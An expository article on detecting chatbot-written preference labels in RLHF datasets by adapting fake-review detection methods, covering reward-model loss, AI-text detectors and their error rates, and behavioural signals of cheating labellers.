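# Detecting AI-written preference labels with fake-review detection methods

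## Preference labels, reward models and the resemblance to fake reviews

Companies that build chatbots pay workers, called labellers, to read a prompt and two AI-generated answers and record which answer is better. Each record is a preference label. The company or researcher who commissions and pays for the labels is the requester. With enough labels, the requester can train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and those scores then guide the chatbot's training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

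A labeller who doesn't want to read two long answers can paste them into a chatbot, ask which is better, and submit the reply. The result is an AI-written label, meaning one that a language model chose and a person submitted as their own. The requester has paid for a human opinion and has no obvious way of knowing that they didn't get one.

Review websites have had a similar problem for much longer, and computer scientists have worked on detecting fake reviews since about 2007. Their methods use the text of reviews, the behaviour of reviewers, and the network that links accounts to products. Many preference labels have no text, but for those a requester can also look for patterns in the scores or measure agreement between labellers. No published study appears to have run the full set of fake-review methods on AI-written preference labels, so how well they would work must partly be inferred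 from research on reviews, surveys and simulated cheaters.

### From the labeller's screen to the reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, collected labels from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed them. Under the guidelines, labellers first check that the task is valid and reject, for example, any prompt containing somebody's real phone number. They rate each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and write 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score. They then record their preference on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and explain it in 10 to 50 words. Labellers may use a search engine but not language models.

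Three to five people label each item independently. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that are closest together, discard the item if even those three differ by more than two steps, and otherwise take the average, rounded to a whole number. Items whose average is a tie stay in the public dataset but not in the training data. Because this method filters out outliers, it removes an AI-written label only when the chatbot's choice stands apart from the others. If two labellers have asked the same chatbot, the discarded label may well be an honest person's.

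The reward model receives a list of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

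The usual way to turn such triples into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter.

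Training means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss over the $n$ labels:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If the model already gives the preferred answer a lead of 2, the label adds about 0.13 to the sum. If the model favors the other answer by the same margin, the label adds 2.13. Each label pulls on the reward difference with a strength of $1 - \sigma$, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so labels that contradict the model move it most. In practice, as Liu and colleagues describe, engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. If they trained only that layer, they would be fitting a logistic regression on the difference between the model's internal representations of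 the two answers.

The loss has no term for who made the choice, so an AI-written label counts as much as an honest one, and the trained reward shifts towards the chatbot's preferences wherever they differ from people's. Even when labels are honest, a reward model compresses many things into one score, and the RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists tone, length, the labeller's culture and the interface among them.

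### What a label record contains

At its smallest, a label record holds an item, an account and a choice. Nvidia's labellers supplied a good deal more: a position on a scale, ratings on several dimensions and written reasons. The labelling software can add data that the labeller never types. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, work with response times, and mention annotator IDs and session timestamps as further metadata. They want these in order to estimate how strong a preference is, since a binary choice gives only its direction, and people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. (That is already a warning for anyone who wants to treat speed as a sign of cheating.)

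De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred all the text on the screen, so that labellers had to move the mouse over words to read them. The software logged every mouse movement while 300 people compared answers, with three people labelling each of 1,000 items. Platforms can also record log-in times and IP addresses, which fraud investigators have long used. However, Akoglu, Tong and Koutra (2014), in *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description*, point out that advanced fraudsters can easily fake both.

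This extra material matters because the choice itself carries so little information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and less when the outcome is predictable. If nine people in ten would pick answer A, one person's choice carries 0.47 bits on average. A six-step scale raises the maximum to about 2.6 bits.

Only part of that bears on whether a person or a machine made the choice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that honest labellers pick the more popular answer on 70% of items, a chatbot picks it on 80%, and a detector knows both rates. Each label from a worker who delegates everything to the chatbot then gives, on average, about 0.04 bits of evidence. Whether that is useful depends on how many labels each person provides. In the dataset of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the median of the 3,603 contributors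 made 67 comparisons. At the invented rates, 67 labels would typically raise the odds of cheating five- or sixfold. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a preference dataset with around 180 questions per labeller, and 180 labels would raise the odds about a hundredfold.

Those figures assume that the labeller delegates every label. A labeller's delegation share is the fraction of their labels that are AI-written. At a delegation share of one half, the evidence per label falls to about a quarter of its value under full delegation, and 67 labels multiply the odds by only 1.5.

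### Five ways a label can come about

An odd-looking record may have any of several causes, and a requester would want to respond differently to each.

Honest labellers can be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They found the inconsistency to be systematic, and their argument does not assume that anyone cheated. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to spot with limited attention. Standard reward modelling misses this distinction.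 A conscientious labeller can look erratic on both kinds of comparison.

An AI-assisted label is one that a person chose after seeing a language model's opinion. Requesters differ on whether they allow this. Nvidia's guidelines forbid it. The guideline for human annotators behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, included sentences about using language models and web search, which suggests that at least some requesters allow AI help. The developers cut those sentences before giving the guideline to AI judges without browsing. Assistance can also be hard to distinguish from delegation. Someone who reads both answers but always defers to the chatbot submits the same choices as someone who delegates without reading anything, and only data on timing or reading could separate them.

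A person who submits an AI-written label contributes nothing beyond the submission. Such labels will probably look reasonable, since a good chatbot picks defensible answers and does not get tired. Random clicking, an older way to save effort, produces nearly the opposite kind of label. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Some workers seemed to choose at random, presumably to earn more per hour, so Ott and colleagues turned to student volunteers instead. On a two-way choice, a random clicker agrees with other labellers about half the time, so a test for suspiciously low agreement will catch random clickers but miss people who submit a chatbot's answers.

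A saboteur deliberately chooses the worse answer, or favours one company's model or one side of a political question. Saboteurs have reason to label nearly every item honestly and cheat only on the few they care about, so their averages may look normal.

### Opinion spam

Sabotage is the case closest to the problem that fake-review research set out to solve. *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (Jindal and Liu, 2008) divides spam reviews into untruthful opinions, reviews that discuss only a brand, and texts that are not reviews, such as advertisements. Readers can easily recognise the last two types, but untruthful opinions are hard to spot. The term opinion spam now usually refers to this first type, meaning fake reviews and ratings posted to mislead readers by promoting or damaging a target. The University of Illinois at Chicago's *Opinion Spam Detection* page, from the same research group, extends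 the definition to deceiving automated systems that analyse opinions, which arguably include reward models.

The records line up quite well:

| | Review site | Preference labelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges | Reviewer | Labeller |
| What they judge | Product | Pair of answers to one prompt |
| Written part | Title and text of the review | Written reason, if the requester asks for one |
| Score | Star rating | Choice, or a step on a scale |
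| Other data | Date, readers' helpfulness votes | Time taken, session, account and device |

Fake reviewers and labellers who delegate their work to an AI have different motives. A fake reviewer wants to move the rating of a chosen product, so the damage is concentrated there, and an investigator can look for a burst of five-star ratings or a group of accounts that all praise the same seller. A delegating labeller wants to save effort and has no target. The requester assigns the items, so AI-written labels should be scattered across the queue. Jindal and Liu concentrated on reviews that go against the general opinion of a product, because those do the most harm, but a delegating labeller has no reason to go against the general opinion.

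Fake-review researchers also had a source of training examples that will be hard to find for preference labels. Jindal and Liu had no confirmed untruthful reviews to train a detector on, but among 5.8 million Amazon reviews they found many near-copies, some posted from different accounts or on different products. They treated these as almost certainly fake and used them as training examples. Matching preference labels are not evidence of copying, because two labellers can independently choose answer A. Looking for near-copies may still work where labels include written reasons, but Nvidia's guidelines prescribe the opening words of each reason, which makes honest reasons look alike too.

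In other respects the requester is better placed than a review site. Of the 2.14 million reviewers in Jindal and Liu's data, 68% had written only one review, which leaves almost no behaviour to study, whereas labellers each produce dozens or hundreds of labels. Half of the reviewed products had only one review, but a requester can have five people judge the same pair. Unlike reviewers, who can read existing reviews before writing their own, labellers normally cannot see one another's choices. The requester also designs the labelling screen, decides what to log and can plant test items.

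### How common the problem is

The best recent evidence concerns free text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text responses from crowdworkers, and 44 of the 100 had noticed AI-generated ones. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI on the survey itself.)

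That figure counts researchers who noticed a problem, not workers who cheated, so it could understate or overstate the cheating. It was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed the problem. But people who worry about the problem were probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions, and only five had used detection software. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Nineteen pointed to overly fluent or generic responses, 14 to strong similarity between different workers, and 14 to leftover markup formatting. Nine had heard from workers that they had used AI.

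Twenty-five researchers excluded the suspect responses, 12 kept them with a flag, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them with no special treatment (a researcher could give more than one answer). Seventeen rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, while 13 took no action against anyone.

No published survey appears to give a comparable figure for preference labels. Estimates for text, such as the 30–40% of crowdworkers that a 2023 experiment on Mechanical Turk suggested, do not establish the rate for labels. Preference labelling may tempt people more, because a chatbot can return a verdict in seconds and a bare choice contains no prose that could reveal its use. It may also attract less cheating where contractors screen for degrees and work experience, as Nvidia's did for specialist tasks. Most of the signs that the 44 researchers used are properties of writing, so a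 bare choice leaves only speed, confession and unusual agreement, which is a weak counterpart of similarity between texts.

### How researchers score a detector

Three measures recur in this literature, and the students whom Ott and colleagues recruited can illustrate two of them. Each student sorted 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake. One of the three called 19 reviews fake and was right about 15. That student's precision, the share of accusations that were correct, was 15 out of 19, or 79%. Their recall, the share of all the fakes that they caught, was 15 out of 80, or 19%. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low unless both are high:

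$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here it is 0.30. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the detector flags, which here is four of the 80 honest reviews, or 5%.

Precision and F1 depend on how common cheating is, and test sets like this one make it far more common than it may be in practice. If 50 of 1,000 labellers cheated, a detector with the same student's rates would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 48 honest people. Precision would fall from 79% to roughly 16%, although the detector's error rates are unchanged. Akoglu and colleagues list this imbalance between honest and fraudulent cases among the ongoing difficulties of fraud detection, and add that false positives and false negatives do different amounts of harm.

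Many detectors produce a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and researchers often evaluate these with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random cheater as more suspicious than a random honest worker, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two cheaters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest workers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the cheater has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. The AUC does not depend on how rare cheating is or on the score above which the requester treats a worker as suspicious, so a requester cannot work out from the AUC alone how many honest workers will be wrongly flagged.

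## Signals in written text

A text-based detector needs only the words of a review, so it can be applied to accounts with no history. Researchers built the first ones to catch people who lie about products. A requester who collects written reasons along with preference labels instead wants to catch machine-written text, and newer tools are designed for this.

### From words to a score

The detector first turns each review into a list of numbers. The simplest list counts how often each word occurs. Adding counts of neighbouring word pairs preserves a little of the word order, so "not clean" differs from "clean". A coarser list comes from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that sorts nearly 4,500 keywords into 80 categories, such as positive emotion, family or references to space.

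A classifier then learns a weight for each number from reviews already marked as fake or genuine. In a linear classifier, the score of a review is

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the count for word $j$, usually scaled for the length of the review, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means "fake". If "luxury" is commoner in the fakes, training will tend to give it a positive weight.

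Near-duplicate matching needs no training. It divides the number of pairs of adjacent words that two reviews share by the number of distinct pairs across both reviews. "The room was very clean" and "the room was very small" share three of five pairs, or 60%. Jindal and Liu used a threshold of 90% and found 55,319 suspicious copies on Amazon, most by accounts that had posted the same review on several products. They did not count repeats by one account on one product, since the person may have clicked the submit button twice.

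They then trained a classifier on the 4,488 suspicious copies among reviews of manufactured goods, using about 218,500 other reviews as genuine examples. Only seven of its 36 features described the wording, such as the share of positive words or of capitals. The AUC was 0.78 with all the features and 0.63 with the text features alone, which is not far above guessing. Some of the "genuine" reviews were probably fakes too, so these figures may be too low. Text features alone reached an AUC of 0.92 on advertisements and other non-reviews, which any reader can spot.

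### Paid fakes and filtered fakes

Confirmed fake reviews are scarce, so Ott and colleagues paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write fake reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They asked the workers to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, favourable review. For comparison, they took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, similar in length, and excluded first-time reviewers to reduce the risk of including fakes.

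Each test used hotels that were not in the training data. A classifier using LIWC categories was right 76.8% of the time. Accuracy was 88.4% with single words and 89.8% with word pairs and LIWC categories together. The three students who tried the task themselves were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The weights show which words distinguished the paid writers from genuine guests. Genuine guests wrote more about the building, with words such as "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location". The paid writers wrote more about the circumstances of the trip ("husband", "vacation", "business"), which fits earlier findings that liars struggle to invent spatial detail. They also used "I" a lot, although earlier research had found that liars avoid it. Ott and colleagues suspect that the paid writers were trying to sound as if they had been there, and conclude that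 no single list of deception words will work everywhere.

*What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) confirmed that warning by testing the same kind of classifier on reviews that Yelp's secret filter had set aside as suspicious. On the paid fakes, the classifier reproduced the earlier result, with 88.8% accuracy using word pairs. On Yelp's hotel reviews, restricted in the same way to popular hotels and high ratings, accuracy was 64.9% with word pairs and 67.6% with single words. Results for restaurants were similar. A classifier trained on the paid fakes and tested on Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels was only 53–55% accurate.

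To find out why, they compared how often each word occurred in the fake reviews, $F(w)$, and in the others, $N(w)$. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w F(w)\log_2\frac{F(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w N(w)\log_2\frac{N(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M(w) = \frac{F(w)+N(w)}{2}$$

This measure is 0 if both groups use every word equally often and 1 if they have no word in common. It was 0.274 for the paid fakes, but only 0.118 for Yelp's hotels and 0.096 for its restaurants, so a word-counting classifier had much smaller differences to use on Yelp. Mukherjee and colleagues think that the Mechanical Turk workers knew little about the hotels and put little effort into a task that paid a dollar. The writers Yelp caught used the ordinary vocabulary of reviews and overused only a small set of words, such as "price", "nice" and "deal", so many individual fakes will contain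 few of these words.

Another possible explanation is that Yelp's labels are wrong about many reviews. If the filter mostly flags accounts that behave unusually, it will filter out some honest reviews, and no analysis of the text could reproduce its decisions. Mukherjee and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because the people who wrote the filtered reviews did behave unusually. But that would also be true if the filter simply selected reviews by behaviour, so it doesn't rule the explanation out.

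A requester should be wary of training a detector on staged examples. Colleagues asked to generate reasons with a chatbot may produce text quite unlike what labellers submit when they hope not to be caught.

### Lies and machine-written text

These early cues come from people making something up. The paid writers had never stayed at the hotel, and their reviews reflected that. A chatbot that has to justify a preference has both answers in its input and can quote from them, so its reason need not lack detail. The labeller who submits that reason lies about who did the work, but the reason itself may be accurate. A traveller who has a chatbot tidy up an honest review produces a true story in machine wording. Ott and colleagues tested neither case, and there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained to separate lies from truth to classify them correctly.

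Readers are also bad at detecting machine-written reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 UK adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, 25 of them real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. The prompt given to o1 asked for a casual tone, varied lengths, hints of personal memories and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the artificial ones, and their confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy. They also tended to distrust highly rated reviews, whether real or artificial.

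Seven language models scored between 35.6% and 50% when asked to judge the same reviews. The o1 model recognised about 1% of the reviews it had written, and xAI's Grok-3 labelled every review real. These figures are rough because the test used only 50 reviews and all the fakes came from one model. The models were general chatbots, so the results don't show that a program trained for the task would fail.

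### Trained detectors on short texts

Programs trained for the task come in two main types. One uses a language model to measure how surprising the words are:

$$\text{average surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so low average surprise suggests machine text. The commercial detector GPTZero uses this average and how much the surprise varies through the text. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are the other type, neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

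Short texts are harder to classify because they have fewer words to average over. If each word's surprise were independent of the others, the random error in the average surprise would be about four times as large for a 30-word text as for a 500-word text. Neural networks do not have to use this average, but they also have less evidence in a short text.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested the three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open-source one. Their human texts dated from before 2020, and four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote matching AI versions. The short texts were 200 Amazon reviews, averaging about 80 words, and 100 restaurant reviews.

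| Detector | Human Amazon reviews wrongly flagged | Human restaurant reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed (range over both types and four models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.5–7% |
| RoBERTa | 31% | 52% | 17–51% |

The commercial tools did far better than the human readers in the Amazon experiment, but they were tested on different reviews, and the prompt for the AI-written ones was less carefully designed to deceive. Chicago Booth's summary of the research reports an AUC of at least 0.998 for Pangram and 0.96 for GPTZero even on short passages.

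The error rates in the table make the detectors look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and type of text that worked best on those same texts. Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels, and a requester would not know in advance which threshold to use for labellers' reasons. They also tested the detectors under fixed limits on false positives, and only Pangram could stay at or below 0.5% without missing much AI text. Its performance largely held up on passages under 50 words, for which they judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable. Those two were also vulnerable to "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to look human. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that most of the detectors it tested had length limits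 and that accuracy dropped considerably once a tool had paraphrased the text.

The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors, from June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a simple prompt. Epoch AI then gave AI models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10–18% of these imitations, and 24–29% of those that imitated scientific writing. A labeller who has written five reasons without AI could have a model imitate them in the same way, and each imitation would be far shorter than 500 words.

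### What rewriting does

For preference labels, rewriting matters more than imitation because many labellers have an innocent reason to do it. For example, someone who writes English as a second or third language may well want a chatbot to tidy up a comment.

For this case, the best evidence comes from Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, who took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and made three further versions of each. In one, a language model wrote a text of its own. In another, it rewrote the human text, and in the last it rewrote its own. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the untouched human texts. The two best were research tools of the first type, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars:

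| Text | FastDetectGPT flags | Binoculars flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI text | 91% | 94% |
| AI text, after AI rewriting | 78% | 83% |
| Human text, after AI rewriting | 31% | 15% |

So these detectors respond to more than whether a human or a model last edited the text. Some features of the human original survive the rewriting, perhaps its structure or phrases that the model left unchanged. Perrone and Romano used small open models with at most nine billion parameters and did not test the commercial detectors, so the exact rates may not hold for the tools a requester would buy.

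Whether 15% is too low or too high depends on the rule the requester wants to enforce. Perrone and Romano treat it as a failure to detect AI involvement. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) counts flags in the same kind of case as false accusations against the writer. In its tests, Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts and one version of FastDetectGPT flagged 20%, at thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives. Misspellings made no difference, but invisible zero-width characters raised Binoculars' false positive rate to 62%. A requester who runs a detector should strip out such characters first.

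### Reasons, corrections and the Mechanical Turk experiment

These tools work only where labellers explain their choices or correct the answers. Classifiers that use only the scores are a separate method. The reasons Nvidia's labellers write for each helpfulness score are roughly as long as the reviews on which the commercial detectors did well. Their explanations of their preferences can be as short as 10 words, and only Pangram still did well on texts under 50 words.

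Unlike reviews, labellers' reasons often quote the AI-written answers they discuss, so an honest reason may contain machine text that could confuse a detector. Corrections are a bigger problem, because a labeller who changes two sentences of an AI answer legitimately submits a text that is mostly AI-written. A requester would have to remove the quotations and examine only the changed sentences, which leaves even less of an already short text. No published study seems to have measured detectors' error rates on labellers' reasons.

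The closest experiment is in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), who paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar in June 2023 to summarise a medical journal abstract in about 100 words. They received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. At the time, GPTZero had caught only six of ten test summaries by ChatGPT, so they built a detector for this task. Its human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from a study run before ChatGPT existed. They collected 320 AI examples by giving ChatGPT the same instructions as the workers. The detector was right 99% of the time on test data, and 97% of the time on abstracts absent from the training data.

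The detector classed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written at a threshold of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) at 98%. These results give the published estimate of 33–46%, although with so few summaries the statistical margin runs from 20% to 61%. The web page had recorded keystrokes and pasting, which allowed a check on the detector. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the detector classed all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the abstract, it classed ten as AI-written. This is encouraging, but five typed summaries are too few to show that the false positive rate is low, and pasted text of unknown origin is only indirect evidence of chatbot use.

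Veselovsky and colleagues deliberately chose a task that is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot, and they warned that the rate might not generalise. Later work supports that warning. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes running the same five-minute survey on two platforms with the same entry requirements. Its checks flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

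The method may be more useful than the estimate. A requester knows the exact instructions and items, and can have several chatbots write reasons for them. Human examples are harder to get, but reasons written before 2022 or in supervised sessions would do. Near-duplicate matching at 90% would probably miss two reasons that a chatbot wrote separately. A trained classifier can detect looser similarities, and Veselovsky and colleagues attribute their high accuracy to how similar ChatGPT's summaries were to one another. However, their study covered only one chatbot, and the workers did not expect the test.

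A requester can also pool one labeller's reasons. At a false positive rate of 1%, an honest person with 67 reasons would typically have none or one flagged. Someone who pasted every reason from a chatbot would have about 61 flagged at FastDetectGPT's rate for plain AI text. Pooling therefore makes up for much of the detector's weakness on single short texts. However, errors may cluster. If a person's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector will misjudge them repeatedly, and pooling will make those mistakes look like strong evidence.

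### Who wrote the reason and who made the choice

Even a perfect detector would establish only who worded the reason, and the requester would still have to infer who chose the answer. A labeller can read both answers, pick one, and have a chatbot polish the explanation or write all of it, and the preference is still human. Another labeller can ask the chatbot which answer is better and then type a sentence or two of their own in support.

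In a hypothetical set of 1,000 labels with written reasons, a chatbot chose 100 of the labels. The flag rates that Perrone and Romano measured for FastDetectGPT are assumed to hold for these reasons.

| Who chose | How the reason came about | Labels | Flag rate | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | In the person's own words | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Person | Person's draft, polished by a chatbot | 200 | 31% | 62 |
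| Chatbot | Chatbot's reason, pasted | 50 | 91% | 46 |
| Chatbot | In the labeller's own words | 50 | 1% | 0 or 1 |

The detector flags about 115 reasons, and a chatbot helped write 94% of them, so it is an excellent test of wording. It is a poor test of whether a chatbot made the choice, which is what matters for the reward model. A chatbot made the choice in only 40% of the flagged labels, and the detector misses more than half of all the labels where one did. A flag is still informative, because the overall rate is only 10%. The result depends heavily on how many honest labellers use a chatbot to polish their reasons, and no published study appears to have measured that for preference labels.

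The requester's rules on AI use affect how to interpret a flag. Under a ban like Nvidia's, an annotator who polishes a written reason with AI breaks the rules, but the preference it explains may be as good as any other. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, one of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated responses had explicitly allowed them.

Labellers who know about a text check can also avoid it while still letting a chatbot choose for them. If they had to write 250 words by hand, they would lose most of the time they save by delegating. But if the explanation needs only 10 words, they can read the chatbot's verdict and type "Response 2 answers the question and Response 1 does not" themselves. The detector would correctly classify that sentence as human writing, even though the chatbot made the choice.

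## Signals in how people work

A labeller who types a short reason by hand will pass a text check, and a choice submitted without a reason has no text to check. In both cases the labeller still has to open the item, spend time on it and click. Fake-review researchers began using records of this kind of behaviour early. A single review offers little evidence, but an account with 50 reviews has a history to examine. A labelling platform can record much more than a review site's public pages show, including individual keystrokes and mouse movements.

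### How fake reviewers behave

Six features recur in the research. Most of them arise because a paid reviewer has to write many reviews quickly and move a product's average rating.

Someone who earns money per review will often write several at a sitting, so detectors count the reviews that an account posted on its busiest day. On Yelp, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about three quarters of the accounts they treated as spammers had posted six or more in a day, while 90% of the other accounts had never posted more than three. A burst is the same idea over a longer period. One measure uses the dates of an account's first and last reviews:

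$$\text{burstiness} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{days between first and last review}}{28}\right)$$

An account that posted everything within a week scores 0.75, and one that stayed active for more than four weeks scores 0. Products also get bursts of reviews within a few days, which can come from either sudden popularity or a spam campaign.

Detectors also use two features based on ratings. The first is the share of an account's ratings that are extreme (one or five stars), since a three-star review hardly moves an average. The second is deviation, the distance between a rating and the product's average. On a five-star scale, researchers divide this distance by four, the largest possible, so a one-star review of a product that averages 4.2 stars has a deviation of 0.8.

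The last two features concern timing. The earliest reviews of a product influence the most buyers, so spammers gain most from posting fakes soon after the product appears. Account age matters because a spammer who loses one account has to open another. McGee reported in *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* that Yelp's filter is more likely to remove reviews that come from new accounts or give extreme ratings, and that not all the reviews it removes are fake. For example, an honest customer who joins the site to complain about a terrible meal has a new account, an extreme rating and probably a large deviation.

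On the Yelp data, behaviour was far more useful than text. Using only word pairs, Mukherjee and colleagues' classifier was about 64% accurate for hotels and 68% for restaurants. Using only behavioural features, such as the maximum number of reviews in a day, the share of positive ratings and the rating deviation, it was about 83% accurate for both. Combining the two gave about 85% for hotels and 86% for restaurants, which is two or three percentage points above behaviour alone and roughly 20 above text alone. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) also treats behaviour as important for detecting real-world fake reviews.

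However, Yelp's filter may select reviews by account behaviour, in which case the classifier partly relearned Yelp's rules. The 20 points are therefore good evidence about the filter but weaker evidence about fake reviews.

### The tendency to spam as a hidden variable

All this assumes that someone has already marked some reviews as fake. A requester who suspects AI-written labels will usually have no confirmed examples. The Author Spamicity Model, which a team with some of the same members published in 2013, was designed for that situation.

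The model gives each reviewer a hidden tendency to spam, $s$, between 0 and 1. Each of their reviews is spam with probability $s$ and honest otherwise. Each feature has one distribution among spam reviews and another among honest ones. Early posting, for instance, might occur in 60% of spam reviews and 20% of honest ones. If the software knew these rates and the reviewer's tendency, Bayes' rule would give the probability that a particular review is spam:

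$$P(\text{spam} \mid x) = \frac{s\prod_f p_f(x_f)}{s\prod_f p_f(x_f) + (1-s)\prod_f q_f(x_f)}$$

Here $x_f$ is the observed value of feature $f$, and $p_f$ and $q_f$ are the probabilities of that value among spam and honest reviews. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer has a tendency of 0.1, 80% of spam reviews and 40% of honest ones have an extreme rating, and early posting has the rates above. A review with both features then has a 40% chance of being spam.

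The software starts without values for the tendencies or the rates. It provisionally sorts the reviews into spam and honest, estimates the tendencies and rates from that sorting, uses the estimates to sort the reviews again, and repeats the cycle many times. A reviewer with many suspicious reviews gets a high estimated tendency, which makes each of their other reviews more suspicious.

This structure suits preference labels well, because $s$ would correspond to a labeller's delegation share. The model allows for a person who cheats on only some labels, so it could in principle estimate that a chatbot chose 30% of someone's labels and identify which ones those probably were.

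The software finds two groups of records that differ, but only the choice of features makes one of them "spam". The 2013 team used what researchers already knew about fake reviewers to scale each feature so that higher values were more suspicious. In labelling data, the clearest division might separate fast readers from slow ones, or mouse users from touchscreen users. A requester would need at least a few confirmed cases to find out what the groups represent.

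The formula also multiplies the features together as if they were independent within each group. A hurried labeller spends less time on an item and moves the mouse less, so the model would count the same haste twice and become too confident.

### Which features carry over to labelling

No published study appears to have measured the six features on AI-written preference labels, so the right-hand column below is an inference from how labelling works.

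| On review sites | In labelling | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews per day | Labels per hour or per day | Partly, since it exposes items finished too quickly to read |
| Bursts | Long sessions, or a sudden increase in speed | Partly, but a newly opened queue causes honest bursts |
| Extreme ratings | Share of "much better" choices | Hardly, since a delegating labeller has no reason to exaggerate |
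| Deviation from the average | Disagreement with other labellers | Hardly, since a chatbot usually picks a defensible answer |
| Early posting | None | No, since the requester decides who sees which item |
| Account age | Time since the labeller joined | Hardly, since an established labeller can start delegating at any time |

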